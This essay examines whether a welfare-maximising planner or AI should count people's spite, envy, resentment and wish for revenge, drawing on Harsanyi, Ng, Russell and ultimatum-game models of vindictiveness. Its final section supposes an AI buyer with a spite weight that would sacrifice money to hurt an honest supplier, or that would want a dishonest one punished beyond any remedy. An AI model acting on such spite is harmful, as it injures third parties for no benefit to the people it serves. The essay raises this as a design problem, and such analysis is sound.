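Ng distinguishes minding what happens to other people from having a pure concern for them. If news of someone's suffering makes a person unhappy, he minds it, and his unhappiness counts like any other. If he would help even at a net loss to his own happiness, after counting the good feeling he gets from helping, he has a pure concern, which the planner should ignore. Suppose one of two equally deserving people must die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Ng thinks most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. Counting that grief is not double counting. He criticises Dworkin's rule against counting external preferences because it would disregard a mother's sorrow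 at her child's death.

Some economists told Ng that pure concern for others does not exist, because anybody who helps others must be happier for doing so. He answers with a story about a devil who offers you a choice of two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. Whichever you press, you will forget this world, so you will never feel guilt or satisfaction about your choice. Most people would press the second button and end up slightly less happy, so they must care about others for more than the feeling it gives them. Similarly, a person who gave up a trillion units to send everyone else to hell would show pure malice.

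Ng mentions malice only in passing, but by his reasoning the planner should ignore an unfelt wish for someone's harm and count any pleasure that the harm produces. Ignoring unfelt wishes protects the old man in the previous section, because his distant enemies would never learn that he had lost his heating allowance. But if a crowd enjoys watching a victim suffer, the planner has to count the crowd's pleasure, because, as *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994) points out, theories that count pleasure must count vile pleasures too. Ng allows that a planner may have to disregard some such feelings because of practical difficulties and side effects, but he does not exclude them on principle.

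Ng's rule also requires a planner to override kind preferences. Suppose a mother gives her child's happiness three times the weight of her own, and the planner could take 2 units from her to give the child 1. Mother and child would both prefer this, but total happiness would fall by 1, so the planner refuses. The case parallels that of the two brothers who want each other's loss, but the refusal seems harsher when the motive is kind. Ng can reply that the mother remains free to make the sacrifice herself. He thinks laws against parental neglect should make children's welfare count as much as their parents', but not more.

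Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, raises a deeper difficulty, which is how to decide which of a person's preferences count toward her well-being. A woman might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to getting an important boost to her career. If all her preferences count, saving the forest must be better for her than the career boost, and no well-informed person could ever sacrifice her own good for anything else. If only some count, there must be a way to choose them, and Sobel finds no convincing one. Ng avoids the problem by holding that only happiness is good in itself, but many people who want to add up preferences do so because they reject that view.

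Sobel asks why even a planner with a good account of well-being should represent this woman by her well-being alone when she cares more about the forest. He proposes that each person decide, with full information, which of her concerns receive the weight she is due. This respects altruists, but it seems to let malicious preferences count again, because a sadist could put all his weight on someone else's pain. Since his total weight is fixed, he would have none left for his own affairs, but a crowd of sadists could still outweigh one victim.

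Hart's and Sobel's objections leave a planner with the same choice. He can exclude everything that people want for others, which is an even-handed way to exclude malice but ignores much of what decent people care about. Or he can count their kindness, but then he needs a reason other than double counting to exclude other people's malice.

### Would malice survive reflection?

A more hopeful view is that the planner need not exclude malice, because people would lose it if they knew more and thought harder. Harsanyi's true preferences are one version. The best known version in AI research is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful machine. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the predicted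 wishes that are broadly shared and not strongly opposed.

The experiments on mental load, and the regret people often feel about acting in anger, suggest that reflection would remove part of the malice. Racial hatred often depends on false beliefs about its targets, so accurate information should weaken it.

More information need not weaken the malice of a sadist who already knows how much his victim suffers and enjoys it for that reason. A more vivid picture of the suffering might please him more. He may also be calm and make no mistake in his reasoning. Harsanyi saw this, so he excluded antisocial preferences separately instead of trusting that nobody's true preferences would include them.

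Hare gave the best reply to this objection. He argued that nobody can fully know what another person's suffering is like without having an equally strong wish not to suffer it if he were in that person's place. On this view, a sadist who lacks that wish does not yet know all the facts. But even if Hare is right, the sadist can agree that he would hate to be the victim while pointing out that he is not the victim. To reach a moral conclusion, Hare also requires the sadist to make the same judgement whichever position he occupies, and a person can know every fact without accepting this demand for impartiality.

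Two features of Yudkowsky's proposal might deal with the informed sadist. First, it imagines people as having grown up further together, which could change their characters as well as their beliefs. But people who grew up in a crueller society might become crueller, so the designers would have to decide which kind of growing up counts as an improvement. Second, it requires agreement. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could produce one, and a victim would certainly disagree. This protects the victim whether or not malice fades. However, if one person's strong objection were always enough, a miser could block any tax, and if it were not, the machine would need some other reason to protect the victim from the crowd.

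Ng raises a different doubt about whether people's informed preferences are good for them. A man may know how likely he is to catch a serious disease from casual sex, agree that the risk is not worth taking, and take it anyway. Ng thinks evolution gave people drives that served reproduction rather than happiness, and information doesn't remove them. He makes a similar point about revenge, which people sometimes pursue even when it leaves them worse off and benefits no one. If he is right, informing people may not weaken their wish for revenge.

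Designers who want to remove malice because they think it is wrong would do better to say so than to build kindness into the definition of an ideal person. Under that definition, anybody who still wants to hurt people has not reflected enough. The filter would always work, but only because the designers had already judged malice to be wrong.

### What each principle removes and assumes

Of the five principles, only Harsanyi's removes an informed sadist's malice without also removing kindness. It does so by relying openly on a moral premise about whose aims deserve help.

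| Principle | What it removes | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Harsanyi) | Preferences that aim at another person's harm | Sympathy is the basis of morality, and it does not require us to help with malicious aims |
| Equal concern (Dworkin) | All preferences about what other people should get, kind or malicious | A person's share should not depend on what others think he should have |
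| People's own wish for a filter (Goodin) | Malice that people disown, would bargain away or implicitly contradict | Some of a person's preferences have authority over others, even stronger ones |
| Counting welfare once (Ng) | Pure concern for how others fare, kind or malicious, but not felt pleasure or distress | The planner is adding up well-being, and can separate it from everything else people want |
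| Idealisation | Malice that depends on ignorance, poor reasoning or passing emotion | Informed and reflective preferences have more authority, and few people would remain malicious |

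## Which preferences would each principle remove?

Harsanyi's and Dworkin's principles would remove the wishes of a sadist and of a man who wants a hated minority to be worse off. Idealisation and Goodin's grounds for filtering would keep both wishes if these people knew the facts and had no second thoughts. Every principle would keep an underpaid worker's claim to fair pay. Envy and retribution are the hardest cases, because envy is hard to separate from what people want for themselves and many people regard retribution as justice.

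### Seven cases

The table applies the five principles to seven people. A spectator enjoys watching officials flog a man. A free-rider who was fined in the last round fines a cooperator in return. A woman wishes the family next door had a smaller house. An assault victim wants her attacker to suffer. A worker is angry that his employer pays him less than a colleague for the same job. A football fan wants a rival team to lose. A man wants a minority he hates to be worse off.

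Except in the worker's row, each verdict applies only to the wish for someone else to lose. All the principles keep whatever else these people want for themselves, such as the neighbour's wish for a better house.

| Case | Goodwill (Harsanyi) | Equal concern (Dworkin) | Own wish for a filter (Goodin) | Counting welfare once (Ng) | Idealisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic spectator | Remove | Remove | Keep, unless he disowns it | Count only his pleasure | Keep, if he knows the facts |
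| Free-rider who fines back | Remove | Remove | Remove | Count only his relief | Remove |
| Envious neighbour | Remove | Remove | Probably remove | Count only her distress | Unclear |
| Victim of a crime | Remove, but contested | Remove | Keep | Count only her relief | Keep, if she is calm and right about the facts |
| Underpaid worker | Keep the claim to equal pay | Keep the claim to equal pay | Keep | Count his pay and his distress | Keep, if the pay is unfair |
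| Football fan | Keep | Remove | Keep | Count only his pleasure | Keep |
| Man who hates a minority | Remove | Remove | Keep, unless he disowns it | Count only any pleasure he feels | Remove, if it rests on false beliefs |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* calls behaviour "malicious" if it expresses a desire to harm others simply for the sake of harming them. By that test, only the spectator and the man who hates a minority are clearly malicious. The others also want redress, a better position or a win, and the principles differ mostly in how they treat these further aims.

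Idealisation is least effective at removing the most clearly malicious preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise argues that following informed preferences does little to exclude unethical ones, so designers may still have to limit what an AI is allowed to do.

The free-rider's wish for revenge is the easiest to remove. He often fines the wrong person, so better information would remove much of it. Goodin's bargain would also remove it, because either player could be the next target. If the free-rider also hopes to stop the cooperator from fining him again, the planner should keep that wish, because it concerns his own earnings.

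Dworkin's test would remove even a football fan's wish for their own team to win, because fans don't play and the wish is therefore about what other people do. Harsanyi's principle seems more lenient, because players accept the risk of losing when they agree to play, and a person of goodwill can cheer for one side. But a person of goodwill could not support a fan who hopes that the rival's striker will break a leg.

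Most fans want their team to earn its wins, so keeping the fan's preference does not give a planner a reason to fix matches for the team with more supporters. Russell makes a similar point about a machine that helps Harriet climb Everest by carrying her to the summit. She would object because she wanted the challenge.

### Envy and pride in *Human Compatible*

Russell quotes Harsanyi's list of what a planner should ignore, "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", and agrees that designers may reasonably, if cautiously, bias machines against these preferences. But he is less sure about envy and pride in being ahead. He considers giving them "little or no weight", but sees a problem in telling an envious person from one who simply cares less about others. He also thinks these feelings are so common that designers must consider very carefully what would happen if machines ignored them. He adds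 that they "might be" essential for self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others.

Vallentyne (1991) notes in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* that people often draw welfare from racist, sexist, envious, meddlesome or malicious attitudes, and that almost everyone has at least some of these. A filter on envy would therefore affect nearly everybody. That is a good reason to work out the consequences in advance, but it does not show that envy deserves any weight. If everyone envies somebody, most people are probably envied too, and they may gain more from the filter than they lose.

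The argument from self-esteem is weaker for envy than for pride. Evidence described in The Psychologist suggests that people with low self-esteem are more likely to feel threatened by other people's success, and therefore more likely to enjoy their misfortunes. Envy may thus be a symptom of low self-esteem that does nothing to improve it. If so, a planner would help the envious neighbour more by improving that neighbour's own life than by holding back the family next door.

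*The Value of Envy* argues against the view that people would be better off without envy, though it acknowledges that historians and psychologists have named envy as a central factor in the Nazi persecution of the Jews. Even if envy has benefits, such as spurring people to work harder, a planner can leave the wish for a rival's loss out of the sum without losing those benefits, because leaving it out does not stop anyone from feeling envy.

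### Taking envy out of the sum

Suppose Bob, whose house is already bigger than those of his three neighbours, wants to build an extension worth 10 to him. It would put each neighbour's garden in the shade, at a cost of 1 each. Each neighbour also envies Bob, and minds each unit by which he is ahead as much as losing 0.3 of a unit. Each neighbour's utility is then

u = own − 0.3 × (Bob's − own) = 1.3 × own − 0.3 × Bob's

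Each neighbour loses 1.3 + 3 = 4.3 from the extension, or 12.9 across the three. Bob gains 10, so a planner who counts everything refuses permission.

The obvious remedy, setting the negative weight on Bob to zero and keeping the rest, removes only part of the effect of envy. As the formula in Russell's notes shows, envy also raises the weight on a person's own well-being. The shade lowers each neighbour's well-being by only 1, but each still loses 1.3, with the extra 0.3 coming from envy. The extension therefore raises the sum by 10 − 3.9 = 6.1.

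This matters when the decision is close. If the extension were worth only 3.5 to Bob, the planner would still refuse permission, because the neighbours appear to lose 3.9. Their actual loss from the shade is 3, so a planner who removed all the envy would let Bob build. A filter that removes only part of the envy gives envious people more say over their own gardens than it gives people who feel no envy.

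The planner can correct this by dividing each neighbour's utility by 1.3 before removing the term for Bob. Dividing doesn't change what a neighbour would choose, so her behaviour cannot show which scale is right. The planner has to assume a scale, and the natural choice is to give everybody's own well-being a weight of 1.

### When status is what the person wants

Little would be left of the desire for some goods if the planner removed the comparison with other people. Russell discusses what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, such as a car, an Olympic medal or an accent, whose value comes partly from being scarce or better than what others have. A runner may want a gold medal for herself, but she can win it only if nobody else in the race does. If the planner ignores how she compares with the other runners, all that remains is her wish to run fast.

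Russell notes that the pursuit of such goods resembles a zero-sum game. Suppose an employee rises from third to first in his office. He gains two places, and two colleagues lose one each. If everyone values a place equally, the gains and losses cancel, so counting status makes no difference to the planner. But if he values each place at 3 and his colleagues value it at 1, his promotion adds 6 − 2 = 4 to the sum. A planner who counts status would therefore promote whoever cares most about it, which seems as arbitrary as rewarding envy.

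A reasonable compromise is to count the wish to come first as a reason to hold a fair contest, but not as a reason to make a particular person win. A runner's ambition would then support building a track but not tripping her rivals. A machine could also check whether she still hopes a particular rival will lose when she is injured and cannot compete, since that wish would not be about her own medal.

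Envy may also be about appearances. Russell observes that people usually envy visible things such as status and possessions, and may not see the hard work it took to get them. Bob's neighbours might envy him even if he were less happy than they were. They want him not to look better off than they are, but may not want him to be worse off in ways they cannot see.

### Anger at unfair pay

A careless filter could easily remove the underpaid worker's legitimate claim. Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues argue in *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation* that anger works to correct people who give too little weight to one's welfare. If they are right, a raise would usually satisfy the worker, and his employer would lose only what the raise costs. Suppose he goes on strike, which costs him £500 and his employer £2,000. A machine that overlooked the raise he hopes to win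 would infer a spite weight of at least 0.25 and might discard his complaint as malice.

Harsanyi's list creates a further danger because it excludes resentment. Suppose a machine divides a bonus between Bob and his colleague Alice to maximize their total utility. Alice cares only about herself, while Bob gives her well-being half the weight of his own. A unit of bonus for Alice adds 1 to her utility and 0.5 to Bob's, while a unit for Bob adds only 1 in total, so the machine gives Alice everything. Russell anticipates the objection that Bob might resent getting less merely because he is nicer, and replies that the model would then need a term for his resentment, which Harsanyi's list would remove.

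Suppose that once Alice is ahead, Bob minds each unit of the gap as much as losing half a unit. His resentment then cancels his concern for her, so a unit for Alice adds 1 to the total, while a unit for Bob adds 1.5 because it also narrows the gap. The machine now gives the money to Bob. If it follows Harsanyi and ignores Bob's resentment, the money goes back to Alice, because Bob's concern for her still counts in her favour and nothing offsets it. Ng's rule avoids this by ignoring Bob's concern for Alice too. A planner who wants to keep kind preferences and remove resentful ones needs a separate standard of fair pay.

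### Does a wrongdoer deserve to suffer?

A woman who wants her attacker to suffer may deny that she is malicious. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to what they did, whether or not the punishment prevents further harm. On this view, her wish expresses a moral judgement, like the judgement that a brave firefighter deserves a medal. It responds to reasons, as hatred often does not. If she learned that the police had arrested the wrong man, she would stop wanting him to suffer. She would think a life sentence too harsh for a broken nose, and she would want the same punishment if the victim had been a stranger.

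Russell disagrees, and in a note he treats revenge-based punishment as a form of malice. He grants that such punishment helps make people behave better, but says it could be replaced by an equally effective policy of deterrence and prevention, which would weigh the harm to the offender against the benefit to everyone else. He gives no evidence that this policy would be equally effective.

Even if it were, a retributivist would not be satisfied, because she thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it deters anyone. Suppose the police find a torturer who is now ninety and too frail to hurt anybody, and nobody else will ever know that they found him. Punishing him would prevent nothing, so under Russell's policy he should live out his life in comfort. Many people would call that unjust even if they agreed that punishing him would deter nobody.

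Harsanyi's principle excludes malice, but she denies that malice is her motive, so the principle alone does not settle whether to remove her wish. The table lists it as "remove" because she still wants another person to suffer. Goodin's grounds would keep her wish, since she does not disown it and, as a law-abiding person, has little reason to bargain it away. She may also still hold it after calm reflection.

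A planner can decide what belongs in a welfare sum without deciding whether retributivists are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences over outcomes from preferences over ethical views, and Chang likewise discusses political and moral preferences separately from antisocial ones. A victim's belief that her attacker deserves prison is an ethical view, not a measure of how well her life is going. An AI can respect that view by giving her a say in the law and accepting the court's sentence, without having to count her satisfaction at his suffering as a benefit.

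Retributivists have their own reason to accept this, because they believe that a sentence should depend on what the offender did, not on how many people want him to suffer. Suppose each year in prison does an offender 10 units of harm. The first year prevents crimes that would do 15 units of harm, and the second prevents crimes that would do 8, so a planner who considers only these effects imposes one year. If the planner also counts the 0.1 units that each of the victim's 30 relatives would gain from a second year, the benefit of that year rises to 11, and the planner imposes two years. The same offender would serve one year if his victim had no family, or a forgiving one.

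The relatives' satisfaction should not lengthen the sentence, whether or not offenders deserve to suffer. If they do, the planner should allow for that once, with a separate term or a rule that depends on the crime. Adding the relatives' satisfaction would count what offenders deserve again for everyone who believes they deserve it. If nobody deserves to suffer, the relatives' satisfaction is only pleasure at someone's pain.

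Ng would still count any relief the victim feels. That seems right if she is relieved because she feels safe, as she also would if her attacker were in a comfortable prison. Counting her pleasure in his pain is harder to accept, because his sentence would then depend on how vindictive she is.

The victim could object that a machine doesn't respect her judgement if it gives that judgement no weight. This objection is serious if a single machine makes every decision by maximising a welfare sum, because her judgement would then have no effect on any decision. The proposal works only if courts, voters or legislators still decide what punishment is for.

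The man who hates a minority could also present his wish as a moral judgement by saying that its members deserve to be worse off. The planner leaves both his satisfaction and the victim's out of the sum, so it does not have to judge whether he is sincere. A court has to distinguish his claim from the victim's, and it can, because she accuses her attacker of something he did, while the man condemns people for belonging to a group.

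## When does it pay to be known as vindictive?

A reputation for vindictiveness helps its holder when others learn of it before deciding how to treat him and would lose less by giving way than by fighting. It can ruin him if they are vindictive too. A wish to hurt people may therefore be useful even if it deserves no weight when adding up people's welfare, and others might take advantage of anyone who lost it.

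### How anger makes a threat believable

Someone who makes a threat commits to harming another person unless he meets a demand, even if carrying out the threat would also hurt the one who made it. Threats are hard to believe for this reason. Suppose a tenant with a year left in her flat tells her landlord that she will leave if he raises the rent by £100 a month. The increase would cost her £1,200 over the year, and moving would cost her £3,000. If the landlord thinks she cares only about money, he will raise the rent, because he knows she would lose less by staying.

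The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a person in her position can gain by giving up the freedom to change her mind. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, explain his idea with two examples: a general who burns the bridges behind his own army so that the enemy knows it will not retreat, and a house seller who gets furious at a low offer. A buyer who thinks the seller is too angry to care about losing the sale may pay more than he would pay a calm seller.

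Economists later developed Schelling's idea into a theory of the emotions. Jack Hirshleifer summarized it in the title of an essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that natural selection had shaped feelings such as rage, love and sympathy to commit people to acts they would reject if they calculated coolly. Anger can do this because it changes what a person wants when the time comes to carry out a threat. A tenant who is furious with her landlord may prefer losing £3,000 to letting him win.

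Experiments support the link between anger and costly retaliation. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reviews evidence that noticing unfairness is not enough to make people punish it, and that they punish more when experimenters make them angry. But in one experiment it cites, people punished less after they had a chance to vent their feelings. Because anger can fade, it commits people to retaliating less firmly than an irreversible step would.

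*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) argues that retaliating makes a person worse off, but being disposed to retaliate can make him better off because of how others then treat him. He gains most if nobody ever provokes him into retaliating.

### Ten units to divide

The ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, shows how much such a disposition can be worth. Suppose a proposer offers a responder s out of 10 units of money and hopes to keep the rest. To a responder with a spite weight of σ, accepting is worth

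s − σ(10 − s)

and rejecting is worth 0, so he accepts if s is at least 10σ/(1 + σ).

A responder with no spite accepts any offer, so a proposer who knows this and wants only money will offer him next to nothing. If the responder's spite weight is 0.25, he rejects anything below 2 units, and a proposer who knows this will offer 2. With a weight of 1, he gets 5. He doesn't have to reject anything in either case. Although spite gets him more money, he is no more satisfied than a responder without it. With a weight of 0.25, for example, he values the 2 units he receives exactly as much as he resents the proposer's 8.

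Spite secures a better offer only if the proposer suspects it. If he takes a spiteful responder for an ordinary person and offers 0.1, the responder rejects it and both get nothing. Suppose the proposer thinks there is a probability q that the responder has a spite weight of 0.25, and that otherwise the responder will accept anything. Offering 2 leaves the proposer with 8 for certain. Offering almost nothing leaves him with about 10 if the responder has no spite and nothing if he does, an average of about 10(1 − q). The proposer should offer 2 only if q is at least 0.2.

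The same calculation for other spite weights shows that larger demands need a more convincing reputation.

| Responder's spite weight | Smallest offer he accepts | Probability of spite at which the proposer should give way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2.33 | 7 | 70% |

A proposer who cannot tell responders apart has to make them all the same offer. If he thinks 30% of them have a spite weight of 0.25, he offers everyone 2. A responder with no spite would be foolish to admit it and would do better to look angry.

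Reed and DeScioli tested whether looking angry gets people better offers. In their online game, proposers offered a responder, played by an actress, a share of $1. Before making an offer, they saw her written demand and a short video of her face, which was either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70%, they offered more on average if she looked angry. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, presumably because people already expect responders to turn down less than half and so had little reason to doubt the demand. But the actress was following a script, so the experiment also shows that people will offer more in response to a display of anger even when there is no real threat.

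*Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory of how threats affect behaviour through beliefs and emotions even where standard economic analysis predicts no effect.

### When others can see the disposition

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study whether vengeful preferences would spread. In their models, people act rationally on their preferences, and preferences that bring in more material resources become more common. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used this approach to explain why people retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the damage, showing that people who want to retaliate can do better overall than people who don't.

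Güth and Yaari assumed that players recognise each other's preferences. Proposers then make fair offers to vengeful responders and low ones to everyone else, so vengefulness spreads. If nobody can recognise vengefulness, a vengeful responder gets the same offers as everyone else but rejects some that others accept, so he ends up with less. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this problem in a much more general model. Macé and colleagues cite them for the conclusion that selection does not favour preferences about other people if nobody can observe those preferences.

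Real dispositions lie in between. Suppose proposers usually offer 0.5, and a responder who holds out for 2 gets it only from proposers who recognise him. In his other games, he rejects the offer and gets nothing. If proposers recognise him in more than a quarter of his games, he earns more on average than an easy-going responder, who gets 0.5 every time.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated a population in which proposers sometimes learn the smallest offer that a responder will accept. When this happened more often, responders evolved to demand more. Offers to strangers rose too, because a proposer who knew nothing about a responder might be facing a stubborn one. Even a modest tendency for stubborn responders to get better offers produced sizeable offers across the population.

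The simulation fixed how often proposers recognise a responder's disposition, but Akdeniz and van Veelen think this would evolve too. Stubborn responders want proposers to know what they are like, while easy-going ones want to hide it. People seem to have some ability to tell from cues who will reject an offer. But if easy-going people became good enough at faking anger, proposers would stop paying attention to it, and stubborn people would lose their advantage.

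Vindictive people who often have to carry out their threats face another danger. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* discusses the "secret handshake", by which newcomers can invade a population that wastes resources. The newcomers treat everyone else as the existing members do, but recognise their own kind and cooperate with them. Responders who keep rejecting offers waste money, so newcomers who avoid such fights among themselves could displace them. A vindictive responder whose threat always works wastes nothing, because the two players still divide all 10 units. The paper also points out that many of these models do not let people bind themselves directly to an action. If people can bind themselves this way, a taste for harming others is no longer the only stable solution, which matters for the design of AI systems.

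### Hidden spite in small groups

Vengefulness can spread in small groups even if people know only how many members are vengeful, not who they are. Huck and Oechssler (1998) prove this in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* for an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, one fair and one very low.

Suppose nine people each play the game with every other member twice, once in each role, and the only offers are 5 and 1. If nobody is vengeful, everyone offers 1 and accepts 1, and each person earns 80. Now suppose that one member rejects every offer of 1. He earns nothing as a responder but still earns 9 from each of the eight others as a proposer, for a total of 72. Each of the others loses 9 when he rejects their offer, and ends up with 71. He earns less than before, but more than anyone else in the group. In a group of eleven, however, he would earn 90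 and each of the others 91.

A vengeful member loses 1 each time he rejects a low offer, while each of the others loses 9 once, so rejecting puts him ahead only if he has fewer than nine rivals. Biologists explain Hamilton's spite by a similar advantage in local competition. Deterrence plays no part until at least four-ninths of the responders that a proposer meets are vengeful. The proposer then does at least as well by offering 5, and the vengeful members no longer have anything to reject. Huck and Oechssler stress that the proposers in their model share equally because they fear rejection, not because they are fair-minded.

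### What people accept and refuse

People behave much more like the committed responders in these models than like players who want only money. Huck and Oechssler cite a summary of three earlier studies in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than half of all offers below a quarter of the money.

Akdeniz and van Veelen used data from later experiments to test whether such rejections could be noise. If rejecting money never brought an advantage, evolution would always favour people who settled for less. Random variation might still produce some people who held out for more, but the more they held out for, the rarer they should be. In pooled data from eight experiments, however, more people held out for between 25% and 50% of the money than would accept less than 25%. This is good evidence that refusing low offers has at some time been useful. It does not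 show that the advantage came from reputation, since the small-group model could produce the same pattern.

These refusals must be a reaction to how the proposer treats the responder, rather than a sign of general ill will. If spite alone made someone hold out for more than a quarter of the money, his spite weight would have to be above 1/3, and only about 5% of people seem willing to hurt an innocent stranger at that price. Akdeniz and van Veelen also cite experiments in which rejections depended on whether a person or a computer had made the offer, and on which other offers the proposer could have made. The commitment theory predicts this, because there is no point in threatening somebody over something he does not control.

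### Two vindictive people

A vindictive responder does well against a proposer who cares only about money. But if the proposer is vindictive too, with a spite weight of τ, he would rather have no deal than offer more than 10/(1 + τ). The responder still wants at least 10σ/(1 + σ), so they can agree only if στ is at most 1.

If both have a spite weight of 1.5, like the two brothers who would ruin each other, the responder wants at least 6 and the proposer will give at most 4. They both get nothing, which each prefers to any split the other would accept. If both have a weight of 0.5, they would both accept any offer between 3.3 and 6.7. That range is only a third as wide as for two people without spite, so a proposer who misjudges his opponent is more likely to miss it.

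Milder spite also makes people more willing to risk a fight. Macé and colleagues explain that a spiteful person minds the damage from a fight less, because his opponent suffers too, and finds winning more rewarding. If each side has a spite weight of 0.5, a lawsuit that costs each of them £4,000 feels to each like a loss of £2,000. They may go to court over a sum that two people indifferent to each other's gains and losses would have split.

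Proposers can also commit themselves, for example by announcing that they never offer more than 1. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this is easier for proposers than for responders, and suggest it as a reason why responders have not evolved to hold out for more than half. A vindictive responder may also get no offer if the proposer can choose a partner who will accept less.

### Mistakes and feuds

A threat of revenge deters people only if they are safer when they behave well. Suppose a farmer beats anyone he believes has stolen from him, and a beating is as bad as losing 10 units. If he catches 80% of thieves and never beats an honest neighbour, a thief expects to lose 8, which is enough to deter a theft worth 4. If he also beats honest neighbours half the time, they expect to lose 5 anyway. Stealing then adds only 3 to the expected loss, so the farmer no longer deters the theft, even though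 his neighbours have more reason to fear him.

Revenge in the standard public goods game has a similar weakness. If players who cannot tell who fined them retaliate at random, members who fined nobody are as likely to be punished as the one who fined them.

A mistake can also start a feud. If two families each answer an injury 90% of the time with an equal injury, one accidental injury leads to an average of ten, counting the accident. If each reply is 10% worse than the injury before it, the expected total harm is a hundred times the original. If each is 20% worse, the expected total grows without limit. Readiness to hit back may prevent many deliberate attacks, but it cannot prevent accidents, and it makes each accident much more harmful.

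Punishment may fail to improve behaviour even when it doesn't start a feud. *Punishment* reports that in two-player games, people who have defected become more cooperative mainly when their partner has cooperated. Once researchers control for the partner's cooperation, punishment has no additional effect. In some studies it made defectors less cooperative, perhaps because people see punishment as morally dubious and lose goodwill towards anyone who uses or threatens it. A reputation for vindictiveness may therefore win a grudging concession but lose help that others would have given freely.

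### Does revenge follow deterrence?

People who take revenge often say they wanted to prevent further harm, but a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, quoted by Macé and colleagues, suggests that they come up with this reason afterwards. When deciding how severely to punish, people pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it would deter anyone.

These findings count against the idea that people calculate the deterrent effect of revenge, but not against the commitment theory. If anger faded whenever revenge had become useless, nobody would fear revenge. A tenant who worked out whether moving out would teach her landlord a lesson would stay in the flat. The threat works only if she wants to hurt him even when doing so is pointless.

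The theory is harder to reconcile with the finding that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do. If their reputation protected them, they should feel safer. Danger may make people vengeful, or vengeful people may have made enemies, but the evidence does not show which.

Even if anger evolved as a deterrent, it can work badly in a particular case. Someone who steals £10 and gets caught one time in ten will stop only if the penalty is more than £100. Anger at losing £10 might lead the victim to take £10 or £20 from him, which would feel fair but wouldn't deter him. Anger also gives people no reason to look for easier remedies. *Punishment* notes that outside the laboratory, people often prefer to withhold help or avoid the offender, and that some small societies concentrate on compensating the victim.

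### Why fining cooperators fits the theory poorly

Taking revenge for a theft discourages theft, but it is much less clear what fining a generous group member would discourage. Suppose one student gives 5 tokens to the shared pot and pays to fine another who gave 20. If the fine leads the other student to cut his contribution to 5, the first loses 0.4 × 15 = 6 tokens in every later round, on top of what he paid to impose the fine. He cannot be demanding a larger contribution either, since 20 is the maximum.

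A reputation for vindictiveness can explain one kind of antisocial punishment. A free-rider who always retaliates against people who fine him may teach them to leave him alone, as seems to have happened in Nikiforakis's experiment. This hurts the group, but Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a commitment can evolve even if it harms the common good. The free-rider is still taking revenge, even if he arguably deserved the fine, so this cannot explain fines on cooperators in the first round, when nobody has anything to avenge.

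Unprovoked attacks might come from prejudice, which can spread without any threat. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) models an ultimatum game in which some players favour their own kind. On a scale of 10 units, a spiteful player offers 1 and demands 5. If he is also prejudiced, he raises his offer and lowers his demand by the same amount when he meets another prejudiced player. With an adjustment of 1.5, two such players offer 2.5 and demand 3.5, so they still cannot agree. Once the adjustment reaches 2, their offers meet their demands. They can then make deals with each other while still driving a hard bargain with outsiders, and spite suddenly becomes common. The model is about stingy offers and high demands, so it is only a possible parallel to fining cooperators.

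An unprovoked attack could also be a display. Macé and colleagues mention the hypothesis that aggression sometimes evolved to show rivals that the attacker would accept the harm from a fight over food or mates. A man who picks on a harmless neighbour may find that others give way to him in later disputes. That requires an audience, which the anonymous students in the sixteen-city experiment did not have. They might have brought the habit from places where people find out who attacked whom, but nobody has shown that the respect a person gains there by attacking generous people outweighs the loss of friends.

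## Can an AI deter exploitation without being spiteful?

An AI can deter exploitation without spite if people know that its rule is to refuse or retaliate, and believe it will do so even at a loss. Spite is only one way to make this believable. Experiments with AI negotiators suggest that agents get worse terms when they yield easily, and that firmness improves those terms more reliably than hostility does.

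### What an exploiter can count on

Suppose a shop uses an AI to buy its stock, and has signed a contract that will make the supplier £2,000. A week before delivery, the supplier demands another £900. Finding a replacement in time would cost the shop £1,000, so paying is £100 cheaper. An AI that always does whatever is cheapest at the moment will pay. A supplier who knows this can ask for anything up to £1,000, just as a proposer in the ultimatum game can offer next to nothing to a responder with no spite.

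A spiteful AI would refuse. The supplier would then lose £2,900, counting the extra payment he hoped for, so a spite weight of 0.035 is enough to justify refusing. But an AI that applied that weight to everyone would also give up £60 to deprive an honest supplier of £2,000. An AI with a purely retributive preference would leave honest suppliers alone, but it would prefer that the dishonest one lose money even if a harmless remedy would stop him from doing it again.

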